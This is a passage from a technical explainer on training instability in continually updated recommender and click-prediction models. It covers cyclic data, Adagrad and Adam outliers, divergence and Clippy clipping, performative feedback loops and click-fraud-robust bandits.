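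In *Semi-Cyclic Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2019), Eichner, Koren and colleagues studied this pattern in federated learning, where phones help train a shared model without sending their data to a server. Phones take part only while idle, charging and on a free wireless connection, which is mostly at night. English speakers in India and America therefore tend to contribute at different hours.

Eichner and colleagues proved that cycling through blocks of data can slow learning severely, even with only two blocks. In their worst case, the error after K cycles is at least of order 1/K, however many examples each block contains. With shuffled data, it would fall as 1/√T, where T is the total number of examples. The best single model in this case is a compromise that training can find only by switching back and forth between the blocks, which it does once per cycle. They cite a model for Google's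 phone keyboard that trained for 1.2 million steps over four or five days. With four daily cycles, the worst-case error would be about 270 times the shuffled one, ignoring constants, though real data may be far from the worst case.

Training a separate model for each block avoids the compromise. In the two-group example, the models would settle at 3% and 1%. However, each model trains on only part of the data, so with six blocks, reaching a given accuracy can take six times as many examples in total.

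Eichner and colleagues also propose a less demanding method. The operator trains one model continuously, but keeps a separate average of its weights for each block and uses that average when that block returns. On average over the blocks, the result is guaranteed to do about as well as the best single model would with shuffled data, however many blocks there are. This does not ensure a good fit to each block. In the two-group example with h = 0.1, the average of the weights during the 3% blocks is only 2.03%, and even the last value in a block is 2.48%. For such cases, they describe a version that also trains a separate model for each block and learns which of the two to rely on.

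The experiment used 1.6 million tweets and a small logistic regression model that judged whether a tweet was positive. The experimenters divided the day into six blocks and deleted tweets so that two-thirds were positive around midnight and one-third around noon. The single model quickly leaned towards whichever answer was more common in the current block. Keeping a version of the model for each block consistently did better, and matched or beat a model trained on shuffled data. Entirely separate models learned more slowly. Because the experimenters created much of the difference between the blocks, the test shows that the mechanism works but not how strong it is in ordinary traffic.

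*Distributed Optimization over Block-Cyclic Data* (Ding, Niu and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to many devices training in parallel. On an image-classification task with five blocks, the accuracy of a single shared model kept fluctuating between 56% and 59%. The block-specific versions reached 65%, and a single model trained on shuffled data reached 62%. With ten blocks, the shared model's accuracy was lower, at 53% to 57%. The comparison with shuffled data somewhat overstates the advantage of the block-specific versions, because each block contained only some of the image classes and each version was scored on its own block.

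Real populations of devices rarely switch all at once. *Diurnal or Nocturnal?* models the day as a gradual shift between a daytime and a night-time mixture, and reports that this matches practical federated systems better than fixed blocks. Its network has a shared part and small specialised branches, and uses the time of day to help choose a branch for each device. *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (2026) allows each device's availability to vary differently over time, but focuses on devices that drop out independently of one another.

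The same pattern may occur in systems that serve language models. *TIDE* (2026) describes a small "draft" model that proposes text for a larger model to check and trains continuously on recent requests. If users write code during business hours and chat in the evening, the draft model may repeatedly forget and relearn both kinds of text. *TIDE* suggests keeping a saved version for each workload, but tests neither the problem nor the remedy.

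A simpler remedy, often available to an advertising model, is an input that identifies the group. If the inputs include the country or device type, each group gets its own weight, and a block from one group doesn't change the other's weight. This works only if the input is present and correct. If AI agents send the same browser label as people, the two groups share a weight, and if the clock freezes at noon, daytime and nighttime examples do too.

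Another option is to mix the data before training. Tang and colleagues draw each batch at random from a moving window of recent data. If the window covers a full cycle, every batch contains both groups and the estimate stops swinging. But the estimate stays near 2%, which is wrong for both groups, and new information takes longer to have its full effect.

The movements described so far respond differently when an operator lowers the learning rate, which can help to tell them apart.

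| Movement | Cause | Effect of a lower learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Passing jump | One bad batch | Smaller jump, slower recovery |
| Lasting bias | Contamination that continues or recurs | Same average error, reached later |
| Alternation from batch to batch | A learning rate too high for the curvature | Stops |
| Swing that follows the clock | Populations that take turns | Narrower swing, but each group's predictions stay wrong |
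| Random walk | Noise in directions that the data barely constrain | Slower wandering |

### What Adagrad and Adam change

The arithmetic so far uses one learning rate for every weight. Adagrad, the method behind the per-weight rates in Google's advertising system, divides each weight's steps by a number that grows with the gradients the weight has already received. In the form that McMahan and colleagues use, the learning rate for a weight is

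α / (β + √(sum of its squared gradients so far))

where α and β are constants, and β is usually 1. They explain the reason with ten coins. If a program flips one coin far more often than another, its estimate for the first coin should change less with each new flip, since there is more evidence behind it. Per-weight rates reduced their ranking error, measured as 1 − AUC, by 11.2%, when a 1% reduction already counted as large.

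But the rule also lets false clicks move weights most when they have the least data. Suppose an advert has its own weight, with an input of 1, and the model predicts a 2% click rate. One false click moves the weight by 0.49α if the advert is new, by 0.18α after 1,000 showings and by 0.007α after a million.

A very large gradient causes a different problem because it stays in Adagrad's sum of squared gradients. The phone left playing overnight produced an error 479 times an ordinary one of 60 seconds. Suppose a weight has already received 10,000 ordinary gradients of size 60. Adagrad limits the outlier's step to about 98 times an ordinary one, instead of 479 times, but every step afterwards is only about a fifth of its previous size. Undoing the jump therefore still takes about 479 ordinary gradients that all point the right way, as it does with plain gradient descent. The step size would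 need roughly a million further examples to come within 10% of what it would have been without the outlier.

Adagrad's sum never shrinks, so the steps get smaller even without outliers. *ADADELTA* (2012) points out that the learning rate eventually becomes infinitesimal, and replaces the sum with an average that gives old gradients less and less weight. Even a model that must keep adapting may not need this change. YouTube's ranking model uses Adagrad, and *Disentangling Adaptive Gradient Methods from Learning Rates* (2020) found that its ever-growing sum isn't necessarily harmful in deep learning.

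Adam, the most common optimiser for large neural networks, keeps two fading averages for each weight, one of the gradients and one of their squares. Each step is the learning rate times the first average, divided by the square root of the second. At the usual settings, each update keeps 90% of the first average and 99.9% of the second, so an outlier gradient's size continues to affect the second average long after its direction has faded from the first.

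Suppose a weight has been receiving gradients of size 1 and then gets a single gradient of 479. The next step is only 3.2 times an ordinary one, but the outlier continues to affect the first average for several dozen updates and moves the weight by about 32 ordinary steps in all. After 100 updates this effect is over, but steps are still only 7% of their normal size. They take about 4,300 updates to return to half their normal size, which is about a month at one update every ten minutes, or about 45 minutes at a thousand updates every ten minutes.

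Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAM*, saw the same difference in a simulation with random gradients. The first average recovered about 50 updates after a spike, while the second was still affected after 200. While training language models, they also found gradients up to 1,000 times the typical size. Setting such gradients to zero improved a small model's final performance.

At the usual settings, no outlier can make a single Adam step longer than about 7.3 times the learning rate, according to a formula in *Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients* (Patitucci and Mokhtari, 2026). The limit disappears if an operator sets Adam's average of squared gradients to decay too quickly. The outlier then fades from the denominator of the step before it fades from the numerator, and later steps can grow with its size.

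Quiet periods can also destabilize Adam, because as the gradients shrink, the second average shrinks too and the effective learning rate rises. Bai and colleagues ran Adam on a simple loss, ½w², with learning rates far below the limit for plain gradient descent. In each run, the loss fell steadily and then shot up when the effective learning rate reached about 38, the limit for momentum of 0.9. No bad data was involved. The loss shot up because the second average reacted too slowly to the growing gradients.

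Some newer optimisers limit how long an outlier stays in these averages. The method in *Training nGPT* (2026) caps how much one gradient can increase the second average in a single update. Huang and colleagues clip unusually large gradients and reset both averages at regular intervals. A reset also erases the information about normal gradients, so their optimiser restarts with small steps and increases them to full size over 150 updates.

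## How a disturbance becomes divergence in large models

In a network with several layers, a bad batch can make the learning rate unstable, because the curvature of the loss with respect to one weight depends on the values of the others. This cannot happen in the click-rate tracker, which has one weight and a loss of fixed curvature.

The smallest example is a model with two weights, u and v, that predicts their product. Suppose the right answer is 1, the loss is half the squared error, the learning rate is 0.1, and the model starts at u = 0.5 and v = 2, which gives the right answer. The curvature for u is v², or 4, so the learning rate times the curvature is 0.4, well below the stability limit of 2. A bad batch then pushes v up, and every later batch is clean.

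| v after the bad batch | Learning rate × curvature for u | Prediction error, update by update |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5, 0.04, 0.00 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5, −2.2, 3.1, −4.1, 4.3, −3.4, 1.4, −0.4, 0.1 |
| 7 | 4.9 | 2.5, −9.6, 29, 112, 11,800 |

When v starts at 5, each update overshoots by more than the last, but the swings also reduce v. After four updates, v is 4.3, the learning rate times the curvature is back under 2, and the error dies away. When v starts at 7, the overshoot makes both weights so large in magnitude that the curvature rises instead, and the model diverges.

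### Micro-divergence and full divergence

Tang and colleagues saw and named two kinds of divergence in YouTube's ranking model. In micro-divergence, the training loss jumps and the AUC drops, but both recover as training continues, and the model can end up as good as one that never diverged. In full divergence, the loss becomes very high within a few steps and stays high, and the AUC falls to 0.5, the score for random ranking.

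A fully diverged model doesn't recover when trained on clean data, because the gradients that would correct it have almost vanished. The ReLU function, a common component of neural networks, leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If an oversized update makes every input to a layer of ReLUs negative, the layer outputs zero for every user and video. Its gradient is then zero too, so later batches can't change the weights that feed it. Tang and colleagues found that the gradients in the top shared layer of a fully diverged model had shrunk to almost zero.

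Micro-divergence is easy to miss because it can end before the trainer next records its metrics. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes the training of a family of language models, reports that half of the loss spikes in one phase of training the largest model lasted four steps or fewer. But one spike raised the loss from 0.9 to 5.4 and hadn't subsided 433 steps later, when training resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

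Divergence is also hard to reproduce. According to Tang and colleagues, the same configuration can diverge in one run but not in the next, or diverge at a different time. To find out whether a change makes divergence less likely, engineers have to train several copies of the model and count how many diverge.

### Why large recommenders are vulnerable

Tang and colleagues attribute both kinds of divergence to a "step size being too large when loss curvature is steep". YouTube's model never converges, so its learning rate has to stay high.

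The *K2-Horizon* runs suggest that holding the learning rate at its peak prolongs the risk of spikes. In the six runs that did this, only 43% to 67% of the spikes came in the first 40% of training, compared with 91% in the one run with a decaying rate. That run also trained the smallest model, so the learning rate may not fully explain the difference.

A lower constant learning rate may not keep training stable for long either. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) found that training tends to raise the curvature until it reaches the stability limit. The curvature then hovers there, while the loss fluctuates from step to step but falls in the long run. After a cut in the learning rate, the curvature rose again until it reached the new limit. These experiments used plain gradient descent, not Adagrad on live data. If a recommender behaves the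 same way, it is always near the limit, and even a small extra rise in curvature can push it over.

Tang and colleagues suspect that a sudden change in the data can cause that rise, but their evidence is indirect. When they drew batches from a longer window of past data, which smooths out changes, divergence became less of a problem for a while, but it returned once the model grew more complex. A shift alone is not enough, because the data shift all the time. In *ELBO_TDS*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that the features in a large production recommender all fluctuated over time, though the changes did not build up much.

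Sharing layers between tasks adds to the risk of divergence. YouTube's model makes several predictions about each video, all of which depend on the same hidden layers. Suppose one task predicts watch time, another predicts clicks, and someone leaves a phone playing overnight. The watch-time task produces a huge gradient, which passes back into the shared layers and changes their output. The click task now receives unfamiliar values, makes bad predictions and sends back large gradients too. Tang and colleagues argue that the tasks can reinforce one another's errors in this way until the model can't recover.

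Researchers tested the role of model size and shared tasks by simplifying a model that kept diverging even at 0.4 times the normal learning rate.

| Change to the model | Runs that fully diverged |
|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 |
| Smaller network | 1 of 3 |
| No layers that multiply features together | 2 of 3 |
| Fewer input features | 2 of 3 |
| One task removed | 2 of 3 |
| Two tasks removed | 0 of 3 |

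The result for two tasks is the most convincing. If removing them made no difference, there would be a 1 in 56 chance that all three surviving runs out of eight would fall in that group. A single surviving run in a group of three is much weaker evidence, since it would fall there by chance three times in eight. None of the runs changed the data, so the table supports the explanations based on size and shared layers but provides no evidence about data shifts.

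The same collapse can occur for other reasons. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) reports that AUC fell to 0.5 or drifted mid-run after changes to the network's design. The engineers suspected that the mixture of items, actions and time gaps within each input sequence was responsible. Lowering the learning rate helped in most cases, which is consistent with oversized steps but doesn't identify what triggered them.

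### Why gradient clipping failed

Measuring curvature directly is too expensive during training, so engineers commonly use the size of the gradient as a warning of steep curvature. Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient above a set size. It multiplies the gradient g by

σ = min(1, λ/‖g‖)

where λ is the threshold and ‖g‖, the norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared gradients, usually taken over one layer. If the norm is twice the threshold, every gradient in the layer is halved. A variant called adaptive gradient clipping multiplies the threshold by the norm of the layer's weights, so that layers with larger weights can take larger steps.

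Tang and colleagues examined a run without clipping that diverged. The model was healthy at step 198,700. By step 198,800 the gradients had grown and the loss had begun to climb, though the AUC had barely moved. By step 198,900 the AUC had fallen to 0.5. They calculated that, even with the best thresholds they had found, both kinds of clipping would have shrunk the updates at step 198,800 far too little in the top shared layer, and not at all in the output layer of a click-type task. A lower threshold might have prevented the divergence, but it could also have slowed ordinary learning.

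They suspect that sharp changes in a few weights are hard to detect from the gradient norm. Suppose a layer has a million weights, each with a gradient of 0.001. The norm is 1. If one gradient jumps a thousandfold, to 1, the norm rises only to 1.41. Clipping with a threshold of 1 then multiplies every gradient by 0.71, which leaves the faulty one at 707 times its usual size and shrinks the other 999,999 by 29%.

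### Clippy

Their replacement, Clippy, checks each weight separately and limits the actual change to the weight instead of the gradient. With Adagrad, one update works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g for every weight.
2. Add g² to G, the weight's running sum of squared gradients.
3. Compute r = g/√G. Plain Adagrad would now change the weight by ηr, where η is the learning rate.
4. For each weight, divide the largest change allowed, λ_rel|w| + λ_abs, by the size of the proposed change, η|r|. The clipping factor σ is the smallest of these ratios in the layer, or 1 if none is below 1.
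5. Subtract σηr from each weight in the layer.

Tang and colleagues set λ_rel to 0.5 and λ_abs to 0.01, so no weight can change by more than half its size plus 0.01. For a weight of 0.2, the limit is 0.11. If Adagrad proposes a change of 0.44, Clippy's scaling factor σ is 0.25, and every weight in that layer moves a quarter as far as it otherwise would. Without λ_abs, a weight of zero could never move. At step 198,800 of the diverging run, σ would have been about a hundredth of the factors from the two older methods.

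Clippy limits how much a weight can change in a single step. A weight of 0.2 that hit the limit in the same direction ten times in a row would reach about 12.7, so Clippy alone does not rule out slow divergence. In a side experiment on translation, a few early trials with Clippy started to diverge slowly before recovering.

The main experiment used a simplified YouTube model with about 200 of the roughly 500 inputs. Tang and colleagues trained it on successive days of data and scored it on the last day. They tried each method at the normal learning rate and at double that rate, then repeated the better setting three times. The table gives the average AUC as a percentage. LAMB is an optimiser that bases the size of each layer's step on the size of that layer's weights.

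| Method | Small network | Large network | Large network with feature-multiplying layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | diverged | diverged | diverged |
| Gradient clipping | 71.68 | 72.07 | 72.27 |
| Adaptive gradient clipping | 71.73 | 72.09 | 72.06 |
| LAMB | 71.56 | 72.01 | 72.05 |
| Clippy | 71.79 | 72.16 | 72.37 |

On the most complex model, Clippy beat ordinary clipping by 0.10, which Tang and colleagues consider very significant. The advantage came from Clippy's ability to use a higher learning rate. Clippy worked best at double the normal rate on all three models, while ordinary clipping had to return to the normal rate on the most complex one. At the normal rate, the two methods performed about equally. Being able to raise the rate safely is still useful for a model that must keep up with changing data, and YouTube has put Clippy into several production models.

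Clippy clips after Adagrad has added the gradient to its sum G, so outlier gradients still enter the sum. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *AdaGC*, their work on language models. Their method clips the gradient before it reaches the optimiser's averages, using a separate threshold for each block of weights based on that block's recent gradients. It eliminated extreme loss spikes in their tests on three language models, but they did not test it on a recommender.

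TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, documents a version of Clippy that can also clip what goes into the sum, but this option is off by default. The default limits, a tenth of the weight's size plus 0.0000001, are also much tighter than those in the YouTube experiments.

### A chain from gradients to weights to loss

In October 2026, Google engineers working on a short-video recommender proposed a more detailed account of how divergence spreads (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding and Mitigating Training Instability in Large-Scale Recommender Systems*). In their account, a shift in the data or too large an increase in model size makes the gradients explode. The large gradients cause large updates, which inflate the weights. The inflated weights then produce extreme predictions, and the loss explodes.

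They compared a baseline, trained with Adam, with four versions of the model:

- **Gradient controls** combined a smoother replacement for ReLU, a step that rescales the values inside the attention layers, and gradient clipping.
- **Weight controls** capped the values that pass through some of the network's layers.
- **Loss control** replaced squared error with Huber loss, which grows more slowly for large errors, on some of the tasks that predict a quantity.
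- **All controls** used everything together.

The table shows the change from the baseline. Root mean squared error (RMSE) measures the error in predicting a quantity, so a decrease is an improvement.

| Version | Gradient norm before clipping | Total loss | AUC, task 1 | AUC, task 2 | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient controls | −63.7% | −3.6% | +0.05% | +0.19% | −0.13% |
| Weight controls | −19.6% | −7.2% | +0.03% | +0.06% | −0.09% |
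| Loss control | −66.7% | −62.5% | +0.21% | +0.38% | +0.16% |
| All controls | −83.6% | −64.8% | +0.25% | +0.38% | −0.03% |

When Li and colleagues raised the learning rate fivefold or used network designs known to be unstable, the baseline models consistently diverged, while the models with all the controls finished training. Clipping was 20 to more than 70 times less active in the models with all the controls than in baseline models close to divergence. This is good evidence of a wider safety margin, but weaker evidence about how the controls handle bad data, since the stress came from the learning rate and the network design.

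The results also fit the proposed chain poorly in places. If large gradients were the main cause of large losses, the version with gradient controls should have had a much lower loss. Its gradient norm fell by 63.7%, but its loss fell by only 3.6%. Weight controls reduced the gradients far less but reduced the loss twice as much. However, these figures are averages over training, so they might not reveal a chain that operates only during rare episodes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot confirm the order of events from their aggregated data.

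Even a detailed log might not show whether the weights, gradients or loss diverged first. In the two-weight example, all three diverge together because each depends on the others. In a large network, the gradient norm can multiply within a few steps, while the norm of millions of weights hardly changes at first because most of them have barely moved. The gradients would then appear to explode before the weights, even if neither diverged first.

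Adam's usual settings limit the length of each step, so one exploding gradient can't inflate the weights by itself; the instability has to last. Bai and colleagues found that the loss merely oscillates when Adam crosses the stability limit briefly, but spikes when Adam's slow average of squared gradients keeps it over the limit. On this account, the gradients grow because the steps are already too large, which reverses the first link in the causal chain.

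*K2-Horizon* tests the timing directly, though in language models. When the gradient norm was one standard deviation above normal, the odds of a spike within the next ten steps nearly doubled. The norm 11 to 100 steps before a spike had no measurable predictive value. Even the rise in the last ten steps may have been the start of the spike rather than its cause.

The Huber result is harder to interpret because that version changed the loss function as well as the model. Suppose a prediction is off by 10 units and Huber loss switches from quadratic to linear growth at an error of 1. Half the squared error is 50, but the Huber loss is 9.5, and the gradient with respect to the prediction falls from 10 to 1. Part of the 62.5% drop in loss and the 66.7% drop in gradient norm would therefore appear even if every prediction stayed the same.

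AUC does not have this problem, and the Huber version accounts for most of the AUC gain on task 1 and all of it on task 2. Both are yes-or-no tasks whose own loss did not change, so the improvement presumably reached them through layers they share with the other tasks, as Tang and colleagues' explanation would predict. But Huber loss also shrinks the gradients of the tasks that predict quantities, so the shared layers may simply have come to fit the yes-or-no tasks better and the others worse. The 0.16% rise in RMSE is consistent with this, but it could also arise because RMSE gives heavy weight to the large errors that Huber loss plays down. Testing a version that kept squared error but gave it a smaller constant weight would help to separate the explanations.

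### How much of the blame belongs to the data

Both Tang and colleagues and Li and colleagues name data shifts as a cause of divergence. Neither group tested bots or accidental taps as a trigger, or compared clean data with contaminated data in an otherwise identical model.

Experience with language models suggests that loss spikes depend on both the data and the state of the model. In one *K2-Horizon* run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from a checkpoint some 50 steps earlier, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there. After a restart from about 3,500 steps further back, the model passed the same point without trouble. The same stretch of training apparently destabilized only some sets of weights. New spikes appeared a few hundred steps later.

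A tiny difference in a model's state can determine whether a training run spikes. Wang and colleagues avoided one spike by restarting a run with the same data and random seed, because small variations in the computation were enough to change the outcome.

Removing the batches that trigger spikes may therefore help only temporarily. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, provoked spikes in language models by training them at high learning rates. Skipping the triggering batches and restoring the optimiser's earlier state only delayed the next spike. Ignoring as little as 0.2% of the text, chosen for its high loss, suppressed the visible spikes, but the models learned less well.

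Corrupted data can still do great damage by itself. *Reactive Optimizers* (2026) tested this by inserting four stretches of random images and labels into the training data of a small image classifier. Classifiers trained using standard optimisers with clipping lost between 28 and 76 percentage points of test accuracy in each of the last two stretches. Accuracy recovered between stretches, so even pure noise did not cause full divergence in this test. Random images are much cruder than bot traffic, and the classifier is far smaller than a production recommender.

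Clipping did little in that test because it limits the size of an update whether or not the update is correct. *Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?* (Menon et al., 2020) proves that standard clipping does not in general protect a model against wrong labels. When a script clicks an advert repeatedly, each false click has the same gradient as a real click with the same inputs. A threshold high enough to leave the real click's gradient unclipped also leaves the false one unclipped, and the model can learn the inflated click rate without any spike in the loss.

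## When the model's predictions shape its next data

Clean batches corrected the click-rate tracker because its adverts kept running whatever the estimates were. In most recommenders, the predictions determine what people see and so what they can click on. An error in the model therefore also changes the data that might correct it.

### Underrated items stay underrated

Suppose people click advert A 3% of the time and advert B 2% of the time. The service shows both adverts for a trial period, then shows only the one with the higher estimated click rate. The learning rate is 0.1 and each batch has 10,000 showings. Bad data during the trial can leave either estimate wrong.

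If bots have pushed B's estimated click rate up to 4%, the service shows B. People click it 2% of the time, so the estimate falls. After seven batches it is 2.96%, and the service switches to A. By then, it has lost about 700 clicks by showing B instead of A.

If a crawler has pushed A's estimate down to 1.5%, the service again shows B. It then gets no new data on A, so A's estimate stays at 1.5% after the crawler has gone. The service loses 100 clicks per batch, or 14,400 a day at one batch every ten minutes. A calibration report would show no error, because it covers only adverts that ran, and B's estimate is correct.

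Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that this asymmetry lowers the average recorded result of every option, even when all the data are genuine. The proof covers systems that favour options with better records and, when they pass over an option, choose among the others without regard to its record. For example, a system might try two options once each, then try the more successful one again. If both have a true success rate of 50%, their recorded rates average only 43.75%.

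That result applies to an option chosen in advance. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that the bias can be upward for an option that an analyst picks for its good record. The advert at the top of a ranking may therefore be overrated even if adverts in general are underrated.

A system that always picks the option that looks best can get stuck on an inferior one permanently. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) showed that this can happen whenever a false belief makes an inferior option look best while correctly predicting that option's results. The belief that A gets 1.5% is an example. The chance of getting stuck may be very small with clean data, but contaminated data can create the false belief that starts the problem.

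Slivkins and colleagues found that, in some models with shared weights, a sufficiently diverse audience prevents permanent failure. An advert that loses among phone users may still win among desktop users, and the resulting data can correct the weights that both predictions share. This correction can't happen if the advert loses among all users.

### Refitting a model to its own effects

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. In its framework, the data distribution depends on the deployed model's weights. The operator deploys a model, collects the resulting data, fits the best new model to that data and repeats. A model is "performatively stable" if refitting it to the data it produces gives the same model.

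They proved that repeated refitting converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where:

- **ε** limits how far the data distribution moves per unit change in the weights.
- **γ** is the minimum curvature of the loss, which must be above zero.
- **β** limits how fast the gradient changes when the weights or the data change.

Each refit then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If any of the conditions fails, refitting may never converge.

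With one weight, the process can be as simple as

w_next = c + bw

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) derives this equation for a model that predicts how long people will watch a video. The platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so each predicted minute adds b minutes of watch time. The rest of the watch time, c, doesn't depend on the prediction. If b isn't 1, the stable value is c/(1 − b), and each refit multiplies the prediction's distance from it by b. The table shows a prediction that starts one minute above the stable value.

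| b | Error after one, two and three refits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 | Settles |
| 0.9 | 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 | Settles slowly |
| −0.5 | −0.5, 0.25, −0.13 | Alternates and settles |
| −1 | −1, 1, −1 | Alternates forever |
| 1.5 | 1.5, 2.3, 3.4 | Diverges |
| −1.5 | −1.5, 2.3, −3.4 | Alternates and diverges |

Negative feedback occurs when a prediction makes itself less accurate. For example, when an app predicts a short trip on a route, drivers crowd onto it and the trip takes longer.

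Positive feedback can keep an error going after the bots have left. Suppose bots raise a video's predicted watch time by one minute, and b is 0.9. The video gets a better position, and people watch it for 0.9 minutes longer than they otherwise would. Real people watched those extra minutes, so a bot filter has nothing to remove. Nearly half of the error remains after seven refits. If the bots stay and add 0.1 minutes to the logged average each time, the prediction ends up one minute too high.

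A continually updated model moves only part of the way towards the weights that best fit each batch. Suppose the data respond at once to the model's latest weights, and a change of one unit in those weights shifts the best-fitting weights by b. With learning rate h, each update then multiplies the error by 1 − h(1 − b). At h = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.99, so the error takes 69 batches to halve, compared with seven when there is no feedback (b = 0). Small steps can keep the error shrinking when feedback is negative. At b = −1.5 and the same learning rate, the multiplier is 0.75. But if b is above 1, the error grows at any learning rate above zero.

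### Noisy refits and strong feedback

Finite batches add sampling noise to every refit. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, with weak enough feedback and large enough samples, the model gets close to the stable point and stays there. Positive feedback amplifies the noise that a constant learning rate leaves. At h = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the variance of the one-weight estimate is about 9.5 times its value without feedback. Averaging the later models reduces the noise, according to *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026). Averaging would also make a live model slower to follow real changes.

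Operators can also deploy less often. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compared deploying a model after every example with making several updates between deployments. Both methods converge when feedback is weak enough. In the paper's simulations, immediate deployment worked better under weak feedback and waiting worked better under strong feedback. Waiting also did much better in a credit-scoring simulation where feedback was too strong for the paper's convergence guarantees to apply. However, the simulations did not include outside drift, the main reason to deploy often.

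Perdomo and colleagues give an example of feedback with a sharp cutoff, in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower. Refitting to only the latest data makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026) showed in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that the predictions approach ½ if each refit uses all past data. They also proved that, however strong the feedback, choosing at random among a learner's successive models gives a stable mixture if the learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

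A second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), finds such mixtures with far fewer deployments, but the number needed still grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. A million deployments at ten-minute intervals would take 19 years, and large recommenders have far more than a million weights. Stability is also a limited goal. The service that shows only advert B is stable because its data contain nothing that contradicts its estimate for A.

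Hardt handles strong positive feedback by penalising large predictions. A penalty of δ divides each new prediction by 1 + δ, so when b = 1.5 and δ = 1, the multiplier is 0.75 and the model settles. If b is the same for every video, the penalty preserves the ranking by c but makes the predictions too low, which matters when they help set prices. The proof also requires every kind of item to keep appearing in the data, so it does not cover an advert that has stopped running.

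### Ranking under click fraud

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and learns only from the results of its choices. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues, 2025) introduces one, M²UCB-V, designed to withstand false clicks.

In a "cascading" model of clicks, a person reads a list from the top, clicks the first attractive item and stops. A click on the fourth item counts as a non-click for the first three and provides no information about the rest. A bot that clicks the fourth item therefore creates one false click and up to three false non-clicks, and hides how a person would have responded to the items below.

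The algorithm adds a margin to each item's estimated click rate and shows the items with the highest totals. Items with fewer observations get larger margins, so an underrated item eventually gets another chance. To resist false clicks, the algorithm estimates each click rate with a "mean of medians":

1. Shuffle the item's observations and divide them into blocks.
2. Take the median of each block, which is 1 if most of its observations are clicks and 0 otherwise.
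3. Average the medians.
4. Convert this average back into a click rate.

For example, if people click an item 30% of the time, about 16% of blocks of five contain a majority of clicks, so step 4 converts 16% into a click rate of 30%.

Regret is the expected number of successful lists, meaning lists that get a click, that the algorithm loses by not always showing the best list. Ghaffari and colleagues give a bound of order

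KC + K log T/Δ

where K is the number of items, C is the total corruption (at most the number of corrupted rounds if each corruption flips a click or non-click), T is the number of rounds, and Δ is the smallest gap in click rate between an item that belongs in the best list and one that doesn't. The cost of corruption is a separate term, KC, whereas earlier robust methods multiplied C by other factors such as 1/Δ. This term comes from an initial phase that collects at least 10C observations of each item, so that at most a tenth are false. The full algorithm does not need to know C, because it runs versions tuned to different values and drops those that do poorly.

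The proof has a serious gap because it wrongly assumes that false observations can't change a block's median as long as most of the block is genuine. In a block with two genuine clicks, two genuine non-clicks and one false click, the false click decides the median. Because the algorithm shuffles the observations, it cannot distinguish false clicks from real ones. If a tenth of the observations are false clicks and people click 30% of the time, the estimate is near 37%, the same as an ordinary average would give.

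Low click rates create another problem. At a 2% click rate, only about one in 13,000 blocks of five observations has a majority of clicks, and the proof requires blocks of more than 100 observations once an item has 1,000. Nearly every block's median would then be 0, whether the true rate was 2% or 3%.

Ghaffari and colleagues simulated clicks from user ratings of 529 pizza restaurants on Yelp, 500 films on MovieLens and 500 artists on LastFM, using lists of ten items and 40,000 rounds. They corrupted up to the first 25% of rounds by reversing every observed outcome. M²UCB-V had the lowest regret on Yelp and MovieLens at every corruption level from 5% to 25%, and on LastFM from 5% to 15%. CascadeRAC, an earlier robust method, had slightly lower regret on LastFM at 20% and above. In a representative set of runs, M²UCB-V's regret was 91.6% lower than CascadeRAC's and 97.35% lower than that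 of CascadeUCB-V, which has no protection against corruption.

The regret bound does not explain these large gains. With 5% corruption on Yelp, KC is over a million, while a run of 40,000 rounds can lose at most 40,000 successful lists. Given the problem with the medians, the advantage may come from the algorithm's exploration. The runs also test recovery from an early burst of corruption, since at least 30,000 clean rounds follow it.

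A production recommender differs from this setting in several ways. The algorithm assumes that click rates never change and that items attract clicks independently, and it learns one list for everyone. It also keeps all past observations, so old data would still influence the estimates after a real change in taste.

### What random traffic costs

Exploration traffic is a small share of showings in which the service picks items at random. Suppose the service in the two-advert example does this for 2% of showings, split evenly between A and B. A then gets 100 showings per batch, and on average its estimate rises from 1.5% to above 2% in four batches. After that, showing B at random loses about one click per batch, compared with the 100 per batch the service was losing while it was stuck.

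Random traffic also weakens feedback. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that if a share α of the data does not respond to the model, the limit on the error multiplier is multiplied by 1 − α. In the watch-time example, placing videos at random in 10% of the data would reduce b from 0.9 to 0.81, so an error would halve in about half as many refits.

When random traffic is split among many items, each item gets little of it. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2020) describes how the Japanese fashion shop ZOZOTOWN randomly assigned some showings to a policy that chose items at random. *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling* (2026) reports that in one position on the page, each of 80 items got about three clicks a day from this traffic. An estimate from three clicks has a typical chance error of 58%. Reducing that to 10% takes about 100 clicks, or about a month of data at that rate, but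 the items' relative appeal changed within a week.

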